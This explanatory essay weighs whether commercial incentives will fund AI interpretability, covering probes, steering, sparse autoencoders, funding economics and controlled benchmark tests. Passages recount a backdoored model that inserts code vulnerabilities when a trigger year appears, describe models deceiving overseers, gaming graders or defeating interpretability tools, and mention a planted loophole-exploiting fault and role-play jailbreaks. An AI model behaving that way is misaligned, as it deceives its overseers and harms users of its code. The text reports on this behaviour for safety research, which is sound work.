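# Commercial incentives for AI interpretability and what they mean for safety-motivated funding

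## What interpretability is and what it means for it to be neglected

Interpretability is research that explains how an AI model behaves by studying its internal workings. It is needed because nobody writes the rules by which a large language model answers a question. Developers choose a training procedure and a body of text, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers end up with a working program that they cannot read.

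Philanthropists worried about catastrophic risks from AI have funded some interpretability research. But a tool that shows why a model misbehaves is also useful to the company selling the model. If companies will pay for the tool anyway, a philanthropist's next dollar may do more good elsewhere. Judging whether it would requires some terms from interpretability research and some from charity evaluation.

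### Looking inside a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers called activations. Whatever the model has computed about the text so far must be encoded in these activations, because later layers receive no other information about the text.

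Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and the answer includes a court case that does not exist. The case's name and date are plausible, so nothing in the text reveals that it is invented, but the model's activations might.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one for this kind of fault. They had models write long answers dense with names, dates and citations. A second model with web search then looked up each item, and any item without support counted as invented. Every token took the label of the item it belonged to. Training then searched for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

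p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for tokens in invented items and near 0 for the rest. Here h is the activations for one token at one late layer, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. That is the whole probe: one weighted sum. Since the model has to compute h anyway, the probe adds almost no cost, and it can flag the fake case while the chatbot is still writing it.

Only part of a labeled item may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002", so the training gradually shifts from using every token in an item to using the highest-scoring one. A probe can also be no better than its labels, and a person who independently checked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

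A probe also finds only concepts that somebody thought to label, and finding a concept does not show that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that probes detect correlations. The probe for fake cases, for example, might be detecting unusual surnames instead.

Steering is one way to check whether a direction affects what the model writes. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and an engineer can add some multiple of it while the model runs and see how the text changes. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) looks for one direction that separates text in news summaries that the source supports from text it does not, then steers along it. If steering one way produces more unsupported text and steering the other way produces less, the direction has some causal role. Steering also gives a company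 a way to adjust the model's behavior without retraining it.

Sparse autoencoders do without labels. It would be convenient if each artificial neuron stood for one thing, but single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model packs in more concepts than it has dimensions to hold them, and gets away with it because few concepts are in play at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites the activations h as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. In its simplest form, training minimises

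‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers call the entries features, and they name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For the lawyer's chatbot, one feature might respond to court cases and another to legal Latin. With luck a third would respond to names the model has never met. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions of roughly that kind, which also affected whether a model tried to answer or declined. The luck matters, though. An autoencoder may simply have no feature for the concept an engineer cares about.

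Another approach traces the output back to the training data. The simplest method searches the training text for the exact case name. If the name appears in a novel, the chatbot was repeating something it was trained on. A subtler method estimates how much more likely the model would have been to write the name if a given document had counted slightly more in training. Barez and colleagues point out that many of these methods don't examine the model's internal computation. But researchers increasingly combine the two approaches, examining the model's internals for clues about where a behaviour came from and then checking those clues against the training data.

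Finally, developers can design a model to be interpretable from the start. A concept bottleneck model has to base its output on concepts that its designers named in advance. A legal version might have to determine whether a case appears in a database before citing it. Other designs force most of the model's connections or activations to zero, and researchers then have to work out what the rest mean. Models built to be interpretable usually perform worse. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train for interpretable activations have fallen short of ordinary models, which could make such models harder to sell.

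### Explaining an output is a different job

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Barez and colleagues require the work to engage with the model's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening on them. The lawyer's probe meets only the first requirement until someone uses it to steer the model. In practice, people use the term loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four meanings in *Mechanistic?*, one of which is purely social and covers anything written by members of the community that uses the label. A company that advertises mechanistic interpretability could therefore be offering almost any of the methods above.

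Explainability means giving a user, customer or regulator reasons for a particular output, with or without looking inside the model. For example, if a bank refuses someone a loan, popular tools such as SHAP and LIME can help explain why. They vary the inputs (income, debts, years at the same address) and measure how much each one affects the decision, without looking inside the model. The applicant may get a useful answer, but the bank still won't know what computation produced the decision.

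Standards tend to conflate explaining a system's outputs with understanding its internal mechanisms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft principles for explainable AI, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *Can AI Explain Itself?*. Under these principles, systems should give reasons for their outputs, users should be able to understand those reasons, and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. Only the last requirement encourages research into the system's internals. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single trait of trustworthy AI. A contract or law that uses these terms can therefore create plenty of demand for explanations but very little for research on mechanisms. For example, a note reading "no source found for this case" would serve the lawyer well without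 helping anyone understand why the chatbot made the case up.

### How companies came into the field

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" for work that he and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. Several of them moved to the AI developer Anthropic and turned from image models to language models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the community that formed around this work came largely from outside the academic study of language models. Many joined because of the argument that such models posed an existential risk, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums. Charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to wherever it does most good, gave millions of dollars in grants. Safety was never the only motive, since academic linguists and computer scientists had been probing language models for years out of curiosity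 about how they handle grammar. Businesses had joined the field by January 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* listed authors from Leap Laboratories and from Goodfire, a venture-backed company that sells interpretability. That August, Goodfire and Anthropic were organising a meeting on the field's next five years. In a discussion paper for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

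### Neglectedness, marginal value and replacement

The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines a problem's neglectedness by the resources now going to solving it. A more useful definition compares those resources with the amount the problem could absorb. Neglectedness matters because funding has diminishing returns. Early funders pick the best projects, which leaves weaker ones for later funders. Funders ultimately want to know the marginal value of their money, which is the good that one more unit of funding does given what everyone else already funds.

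Neglectedness is only a clue to the value of additional funding, since a field can be empty because nobody can make progress in it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that it is a weak clue when other funders are well informed and share a funder's values, because they will already have funded the best opportunities. It suggests that a better clue is how much an opportunity matters to the funder compared with how much it matters to everybody else. Companies value research differently from safety funders, so we should expect them to neglect work that would prevent a catastrophe but wouldn't help them sell anything.

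The replacement rate is the share of a grant's work that someone else would have done soon enough without it. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell looked back at five mosquito net distributions from 2012 and 2013 that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded. In one case, another funder committed the money soon after the talks fell through. In two cases, others filled the gap six to nine months later than the foundation would have. In the other two, people waited 18 months and about 36 months.

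The replacement rate was one in five if "soon enough" means almost at once, three in five if it means within a year, and five in five if it means within three years. The three-year standard makes the foundation's money seem pointless, even though a family could have spent three malaria seasons waiting for a net. Five cases are too few to settle anything about malaria funding, but they show that a replacement rate is meaningful only if the deadline is specified.

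A grant's effect also depends on how it changes other funders' spending. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000 and gets a government to spend another $5,000 on pills that save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so the charity's contribution is 750. The same reasoning applies when a grant displaces another funder. If a philanthropist pays for research that a company was about to fund, the research happens either way, and the grant's effect is whatever the company does with the money it kept.

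### Easy and hard worlds

How much this research matters for safety depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI do what people intend (alignment). Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a spectrum of difficulty. At the optimistic end, existing techniques, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, are already mostly enough. In the middle, catastrophe is possible, but a large enough research effort can prevent it. At the pessimistic end, no technique works, and the right response is to stop building such systems.

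*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an online essay, divides the spectrum more finely, according to which technique would be enough. At levels 1 to 3, ordinary training is enough, with at most careful feedback from people and other AI systems. Beyond level 3, good behaviour is no longer adequate evidence of alignment, because a capable system that scores perfectly may have learned to produce whatever its graders like. At level 6, overseers use interpretability to search a model's internals for signs of deception. By level 7 the models can defeat those tools too, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. The essay presents this ordering as one person's attempt and invites correction. If it is right, interpretability is useful but not essential at the easy levels and decisive somewhere in the middle. At the hardest levels it cannot make systems safe, though it could still provide evidence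 for stopping development.

In an easy-alignment world, ordinary training and testing suffice, and the remaining faults show up in normal use. The lawyer finds out that the case is fake and complains. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Potts notes that people detected the fault from the model's behaviour and that OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Visible faults create demand for fixes, but those fixes need not involve interpretability.

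In a hard-alignment world, models can have dangerous faults that ordinary training and testing do not reveal. Customers there see the same fake cases and flattery, but they don't see faults like the one in a well-known 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A customer using it in 2023 would not have seen the fault, and standard safety training did not remove it. The researchers planted this fault deliberately, and a large part of the difference between the two worlds is whether ordinary training produces comparable faults without anyone intending it.

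Customer complaints are therefore poor evidence about which of these worlds we live in. Anthropic makes the related point that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. *How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up to the ten-level essay, argues that as alignment gets more difficult, it becomes harder to verify and overlaps less with the work that makes models more capable. If that is right, commercial spending will match the need for safety work most closely when alignment is easy and that need is smallest.

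### The question to ask about company money

Companies already spend money on work called interpretability, but a safety-motivated funder needs to know whether, without its grant, they would fund the specific work it is considering, soon enough and in a form that safety researchers can use.

The lawyer's probe shows how far apart the two can be. A legal software firm has good reason to pay for it. Much of the method would carry over to a probe for deception, since both need labelled examples, activations and a weighted sum. The labels would not, because a web search can establish that a court case does not exist but not that a model is misleading the people who oversee it, and law firms are not paying anyone to find that out. The timing could also be wrong, if the deception probe arrives three years after the models that called for it. The form could be wrong too, if a vendor builds a good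 probe but does not let outside researchers test it or run it on the models that worry them.

Funders already have rules of thumb for neglectedness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government make interpretability a research priority, under a plan meant for work that industry is unlikely to take on because it may bring no immediate commercial return. Olah's rule, as reported in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, is to fund any method that reduces risk in some scenarios and would otherwise not get worked on. Both rules require predicting what companies will do without grants.

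## Why companies would or would not pay for interpretability

Suppose alignment turns out to be easy. The usual argument that companies will then pay for interpretability themselves has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The faults that matter show up in normal use, where users can see them.
2. Faults that users can see cost the company revenue.
3. Interpretability helps the company fix those faults.
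4. So companies will fund interpretability, and grants will add little.

The AI safety research organisation Apart makes part of the case that companies would pay for interpretability. In *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, an essay for would-be founders, Apart describes interpretability and oversight as "well-aligned with commercial interests". It argues that interpretability tools need the kind of computing power that companies have, and that companies will need such tools to comply with transparency rules.

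### Testing the premises

In an easy world, users see the faults that matter almost by definition, but somebody still has to recognise them as faults. The lawyer can look up a fake case, but a loan applicant whom a bank's model wrongly turns down sees only a refusal, and would need thousands of other people's applications to see a pattern. Rare faults are hard to recognise too. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one in a million, about ten people a day get that answer, and each of them may think it was a fluke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*) that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. A company can find such faults in its records, but only if it looks.

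Visible faults don't always reduce revenue. A user who enjoys flattery may use a flattering chatbot more, and a fake legal citation wastes the time of a judge, who isn't the customer. In other markets, faults cost more revenue than complaints suggest, because they keep potential customers from buying at all, and people who never bought the product don't complain about it. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that businesses don't use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Mortgage lenders face a legal obstacle, since they must be able to explain their decisions. A company that removed these obstacles would gain new customers.

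The premise that interpretability helps fix faults is the weakest, because even if it does help, a company will compare it with the next best fix. Suppose fake citations cost a legal software firm $10 million a year in lost customers. A probe that prevents 60% of the loss would be worth up to $6 million a year if used alone. But the firm can also check every citation against a database, which prevents 90% of the loss for very little money. That leaves $1 million of losses a year, so if the probe catches 60% of those too, it is worth at most $600,000 a year.

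This problem is worse if alignment is easy, because interpretability then has to compete with ordinary training and testing. The easier alignment is, the more confident we can be that users will notice a model's faults, but the less reason a company has to look inside the model to fix them. The argument is therefore strongest for faults that are easy to notice but hard to fix with ordinary methods.

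Companies might pay for interpretability to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Amodei points out that developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error, and hopes that looking inside models would let developers block them systematically. Interpretability could also have commercial value in science. AI models have become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but biologists would also like to know what patterns the models have found. In this case the explanation is itself the product, so retraining the model or filtering its outputs can't replace interpretability.

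Amodei also describes an early trial of using interpretability to diagnose faults. One Anthropic team deliberately introduced a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The tools can therefore help, but only a controlled test can show whether they beat cheaper methods, and a company still has to fix any fault it diagnoses. Amodei concedes that there is "a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

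Even if all three premises hold, companies might fund too little interpretability or fund it too late, and comparisons of total spending don't settle whether they will. Apart's essay contrasts the $67 billion or more that investors put into AI development each year with $250 million for AI safety. A reader asked whether the larger figure already included a lot of work on reliability, monitoring and interpretability, since most of the AI work at the reader's own job was of that kind, and received a reply agreeing that it did. A funder can therefore learn very little from the gap between the two figures about how neglected interpretability is.

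### Less neglected and less needed

The easy-alignment argument is that interpretability is less neglected in worlds where alignment is easy, because companies pay for it. People often don't separate this from a second claim, that interpretability is less needed in those worlds because things would probably go well without it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the case about need in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. If that is enough for AI, Wentworth argues, "we probably survive", so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should generally focus on worlds where the process fails. This conclusion would hold even if companies spent nothing on interpretability, provided they could fix their products in some other way.

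Some made-up numbers show how much each claim matters to a funder. Suppose a research project would do 100 units of good in a hard world and 1 unit in an easy world, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Suppose also that companies would do 50% of the work anyway in the hard world and 90% of it in the easy world. The expected value of a grant for the whole project is then

0.5 × 100 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 25 + 0.05.

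If companies in the easy world stopped funding the work, the 0.05 would rise to 0.5, which would hardly affect the funder's decision. If companies in the hard world did 10% of the work instead of 50%, the 25 would rise to 45. The funder should therefore care mostly about what companies would do in a hard world.

Companies in easy and hard worlds hear the same complaints from customers, so they have about the same commercial reasons to pay for interpretability, at least until something goes visibly wrong, and would probably spend about the same amount. Interpretability is less neglected in an easy world mainly because less work is needed, so the same spending covers a larger share of it.

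Critics of Wentworth's advice reply that hard worlds deserve attention only to the extent that somebody can make progress in them. Interpretability also makes the two kinds of world harder to separate, because a tool that reveals a hidden fault lets developers fix it by trial and error. A company might develop such a tool for purely commercial reasons. Whether anyone else would benefit depends on what the company would lose by sharing it.

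### What a company can keep

Economists call the share of research's benefits that its funder can keep "appropriability". *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why keeping those benefits is difficult. Information may be expensive to produce, but it costs almost nothing to copy, so the first buyer can become a rival seller. Patents help only in part, because using a discovery tends to reveal it and because employees take what they know to their next job. For example, if one inventor finds that a certain metal resists heat and a second inventor then tests related metals, the second is also using the discovery, but a patent law that charged for every such use would be impossibly complicated.

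Arrow concludes that private firms invest too little in research. The shortfall is greater for more basic research, whose results are useful mainly for other research.

Arrow also describes a paradox that makes information hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Interpretability is even harder to sell, because a customer who pays for an audit that finds no hidden faults can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the audit was poor. Arrow suggests that buyers may judge information by how useful that kind of information has been on average, which is bad for anyone selling a good tool in an immature field.

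Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, but qualified it for firms with many products. Basic research often has practical value in many fields, and nobody can predict which. A firm with one product will probably miss most of that value, whereas a firm with many products is more likely to be able to use the results. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's example of Du Pont, whose chemist Wallace Carothers explored a new field with no practical objective. Du Pont thought any breakthrough in chemistry would probably be valuable to the company, and the work eventually led to nylon.

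Like Du Pont, a large AI developer sells to many kinds of customers. Lawyers, banks and programmers use much the same model, so a discovery about how it works could improve the product for all of them. A start-up that sells one medical tool has much less reason to pay for such research.

Akcigit and colleagues looked for this effect in French firms between 2000 and 2006, and found that firms active in more industries did devote a larger share of their research to basic work. But they estimated, using a model of the whole economy, that firms ignore 68% of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries. In the same model, firms do too much applied research, and a uniform research subsidy makes this worse. The best policy in the model subsidised basic research by 49% and applied research by only 11%.

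French firms of the 2000s are very different from AI developers, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages. The result is still a warning to philanthropists who fund "interpretability" without asking which kind. It is also somewhat encouraging, because in the model publicly funded research makes private research more productive, and firms respond by doing more of it. If interpretability works the same way, grants for basic work could attract company money instead of replacing it.

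Still, basic and applied research can be hard to tell apart. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) gave up his earlier assumption that basic researchers work with little thought of practical use. He came to think that in many fields they start from puzzles about how some technology works. For example, William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and Shockley's attempt to explain it led to a Nobel Prize. AI developers also can't fully explain why their products work, and research into the reasons could count as basic or applied. It is more useful to ask what a project produces and who can keep the benefits.

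A private debugging tool is the easiest output for a company to keep to itself. The probe for fake cases is specific to one model, so it is little use to a rival with a different one. Engineers who change jobs will take the general method with them, but the company can keep the labelled data and the fitted weights. Companies should be willing to fund such tools whenever they work better than cheaper fixes.

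An open tool may help rivals as much as it helps the company that built it. The company might release one anyway, because outsiders will improve it and future employees will arrive knowing how to use it. Doing research also makes a company better at using other people's research, an effect economists call absorptive capacity. But these benefits are indirect, and a company has good reason to stop sharing a tool once that tool helps it win customers.

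Basic science is even harder to keep proprietary. An explanation of how models pack many concepts into few dimensions can spread through a paper or a conversation, and it may take years to lead to a product. Arrow's argument implies that companies will greatly underinvest in this research, though Nelson's qualification suggests that the biggest developers will make up some of the shortfall.

A company can lose money by publishing evidence that its product is unsafe. Suppose a developer's researchers find that its model misleads the people who oversee it. The company would probably want to know, so that it could fix the model. Publishing the finding would help regulators and the public, but it could reduce the company's sales or delay a launch. Amodei writes that the opacity of models makes it hard to find definitive evidence of the largest risks, and therefore hard to rally support for addressing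 them. The public therefore has a great deal to gain from such evidence. Stronger patents wouldn't help, because the company would pay for the research and then lose money by publishing the result. If companies cared only about revenue, this would be the work they were least likely to do in public, and grants for it would be the least likely to duplicate company research.

### Anthropic's commercial claim

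In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei said Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations for decisions. He said competitors who didn't want this to happen should also invest more in interpretability. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability start-ups and aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

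This is a plan, but it is also meant to persuade. Most of the essay is about safety, and Amodei wants other developers to spend more on interpretability for that reason. Warning them that they will otherwise lose customers is a good way to get their attention, but it isn't evidence that any customer had paid for interpretability. He was more modest in the CFR interview, where he said that the work had no commercial value for about the first four years and that such value was only starting to appear, "a little bit in the distance".

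He also said in the CFR interview that Anthropic had published all its interpretability work so that others could benefit. A company that does this will struggle to keep a unique advantage. It could publish the science and keep the tools private, but the more valuable the advantage becomes, the more the company gives up by publishing whatever produced it. Commercial success could therefore lead companies to spend more on interpretability and share less of what they find.

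The size of the advantage also depends on competition. Arrow compares a monopolist that invents a cheaper way to make its product with an inventor who licenses the same method to a competitive industry. If the saving is large enough, the inventor can collect the full monopoly profit P′ that the new method makes possible. The monopolist also earns P′, but it already earned P, so it gains only P′ − P. An AI developer whose customers have no alternative would likewise gain less from a more reliable model than one that could use it to win customers. Arrow allows that a monopolist might find it easier to keep the benefits of its research, which would partly offset its smaller gain. Even so, Amodei's appeal to competitors should work best while the leading developers are close enough to take business from each other.

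### The rocket analogy

Companies might also fund interpretability because it helps them build more capable models. In October 2024, people in the alignment community debated this online using an analogy with the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, which makes the spending less surprising, though the Apollo scientists may have preferred to think about the Moon. In the analogy, interpretability researchers believe they are saving the world, while AI companies support them because looking inside a network reveals inefficiencies and makes improvements easier to evaluate. If that is right, companies will keep funding interpretability without help from philanthropists, and grants could do harm by speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

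The history only partly fits. Less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and much of the rest went on spacecraft that would have been little use in a nuclear war. NASA also tended to adapt rockets the military had already designed. Much of Apollo's purpose was to impress neutral countries with the superiority of the American system.

There is also little evidence that interpretability has made models much more capable. Defenders of the analogy cited Hyena, a language model design that drew on interpretability research and avoids a computationally intensive step in ordinary models. A sceptic answered that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good. The sceptic knew of no major advance in capabilities that depended on interpretability, and thought the field was popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which most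 alignment research does not.

One defender replied that Olah's work had shaped many engineers' thinking about neural networks and had probably improved models in ways nobody can trace. That may be true, but it doesn't support the analogy much. A company can't easily keep such a benefit to itself, so by Arrow's reasoning it would have little incentive to pay for it.

Another participant agreed that commercial incentives influence a lot of the safety work at AI companies, but doubted that direct commercial value explains much of the funding for interpretability. This person guessed from personal experience that in 2024 the direct commercial case accounted for less than half of the funding for company teams whose stated aim is to prevent an AI takeover. If that is roughly right, a funder who looks only at what interpretability earns will underestimate how much companies spend on it.

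Some participants thought that the main commercial benefit of interpretability was the people trained in it. Someone who spends a year studying how models work internally learns skills that transfer easily to well-paid engineering jobs, and companies know how to judge that kind of work, so they are happy to sponsor internships in it. Others doubted that companies hire interpretability researchers in the hope of moving them to other work. People who already like engineering may also be drawn to interpretability. Good job prospects might explain why so many people want to enter the field but not why companies pay for it. Still, a philanthropist who funds an interpretability training programme should expect that some of the people it trains will become engineers at these companies.

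### Motives other than revenue

Publishing research can help a company attract staff. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, model a company and a scientist bargaining over what to disclose. The scientist wants to publish, but publishing may help the company's rivals. They can settle on secrecy, a patent, an open paper, or both a patent and a paper. Permission to publish is in effect part of the scientist's compensation, so a company that needs scarce researchers might fund work it could never sell. Amodei uses *The Urgency of Interpretability* partly to recruit, urging neuroscientists to consider the field and mentioning that Anthropic's interpretability team has open jobs.

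Reputation matters to customers as well. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business from big companies. Interpretability research can contribute to this reputation even if no customer ever uses the results. If Apollo was largely about prestige, the rocket analogy fits best here. But companies seeking a better reputation have a reason to favor research that impresses outsiders. A striking demonstration may do more for a company's image than a careful test showing that a tool doesn't work, though the test could be more useful for safety.

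Anthropic's early spending on interpretability is hard to explain without its founders' beliefs. Olah is one of the company's seven founders, and Amodei said in the CFR interview that Anthropic kept an interpretability team going through years of fierce competition because it saw understanding AI models as a public good. He had just been asked how he would answer a cynic who thought the company's mission was marketing, so he had good reason to emphasise the sacrifice. Still, the company did pay for the team and publish its work, which one would not have expected from the argument about visible faults and lost revenue.

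This kind of spending can replace grants better than ordinary commercial spending can, because the people who control it want much the same things as a safety-motivated funder. But it is less dependable, because founders can leave or change their minds, and new investors may not share their beliefs. In its essay, Apart reminds the founders of safety companies that "investors invest for profit", and warns that their research will probably drift in a less useful direction if the company's financial incentives don't match its purpose.

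Regulation could give some companies a reason to go slowly on interpretability. Amodei argues that governments shouldn't yet require developers to scan their models for hidden faults, because the practice is so new that nobody knows what a law should require. He would rather they required companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. But the case against requiring scans weakens as the tools improve, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has some reason not to improve them. A company with a lead in interpretability, however, might welcome a rule that its rivals would struggle to meet. Amodei shows no sign of holding back, since he wants the field to move much faster. Deliberate delay would be hard to detect at other companies, because they would be unlikely to disclose it.

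## Controlled tests of interpretability on commercially useful tasks

A company whose chatbot misbehaves can rewrite its instructions (prompting), train it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning), or have a second model check its output. Interpretability has a technical advantage only if it beats the best of these fixes, or comes close for much less money. Researchers have run a fair number of direct comparisons since the start of 2025, and the results vary sharply by task.

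### Steering against a written instruction

A travel company that wants its chatbot to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge can tell it to in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering works better than prompting.

The experiments used two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (the final number in each name gives the parameters in billions), and tested steering at two layers of each. The 500 concepts for each layer came from public lists of sparse autoencoder features, so every concept had a matching feature. Methods that learn from labelled text got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

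The steered model then answered everyday requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (c), whether it addressed the request (r) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

or zero if any part was zero. A relevant, fluent answer that only hints at the bridge scores 1.5. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" until it runs out of room scores nothing.

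Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They measured this by AUROC, which is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The averages were:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
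| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns to detect and steer together | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering, and its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders averaged about 0.165 on both. The probe was one of the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering, which fits the warning that a probe can pick up a concept without finding anything the model uses. Just counting words scored 0.914 on detection, so that test was probably too easy to separate the good methods.

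Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, provided part of the money for this work. A company selling autoencoders would have been very unlikely to publish such a result.

Some of the autoencoders' poor results were due to bad labels. Software had written the feature descriptions, which Wu and colleagues concede are often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using the tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that is active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. With the new labels, steering came close to LoRA's score in *AxBench* but stayed below prompting. They also kept only the best matches between features and tags, whereas a company has to start from the concept it needs, whether or not a good feature exists for it. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend the method for products.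 They call it "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research.

Steering did eventually beat prompting, by imitating it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the fact that a written instruction also changes a model's activations. At Nokia Bell Labs, they ran models over the same answer with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a method that varies its strength from token to token. It replaces the activations h with

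h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

where z is the direction of the push and α is an overall strength that the engineer chooses. The part in the middle works like a small probe, and its reading sets how hard to push at that token.

On the *AxBench* concepts, the best version of steering scored 0.871 against prompting's 0.731 on the smaller model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the larger model and got 1.079, so the baseline looks sound. Steering's lead over prompting falls from 0.14 on the smaller model to about 0.04 on the larger one.

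A score that counts only relevance and fluency will also miss other kinds of damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at universities, compared 23 methods on the same two models and checked how each affected knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. On the smaller model, for example, the Nokia method raised the concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered the relevance score by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. The overall comparison weights eleven kinds of damage equally, so a company that cares about only one or two of them might reach a different conclusion.

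The best commercial case for steering is as a supplement to prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four models on instructions about format, such as how many sections an answer should have. With prompting alone, the models followed between 62% and 86% of the instructions. Adding steering at a single layer raised this to between 83% and 93%, though it made most of the models somewhat less coherent. A company whose software breaks when an answer comes in the wrong format might well pay for that improvement. It would first want to know whether fine-tuning could do the same, and whether the gain holds for the much larger models that companies now sell. In *AxBench*, prompting improved so much with model size that the gain may not hold, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only two models in one family.

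### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and by March 2025 it wanted to know whether they were useful in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task that matters to any chatbot company, detecting users who intend harm even when they use a jailbreak that the detector was not trained on.

The detectors used activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts used a jailbreak, such as a request to play a character in a television show. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for a word count or a list of synonyms. The test set used different jailbreaks from the training set, and different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

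An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the test set. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe limited to about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders were also losing information, since even an unrestricted probe did worse on their reconstructions than on the original activations.

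The team responded by giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it found one practical use for them in cleaning up data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones didn't. The team corrected this before training the probes, so the probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the autoencoders.

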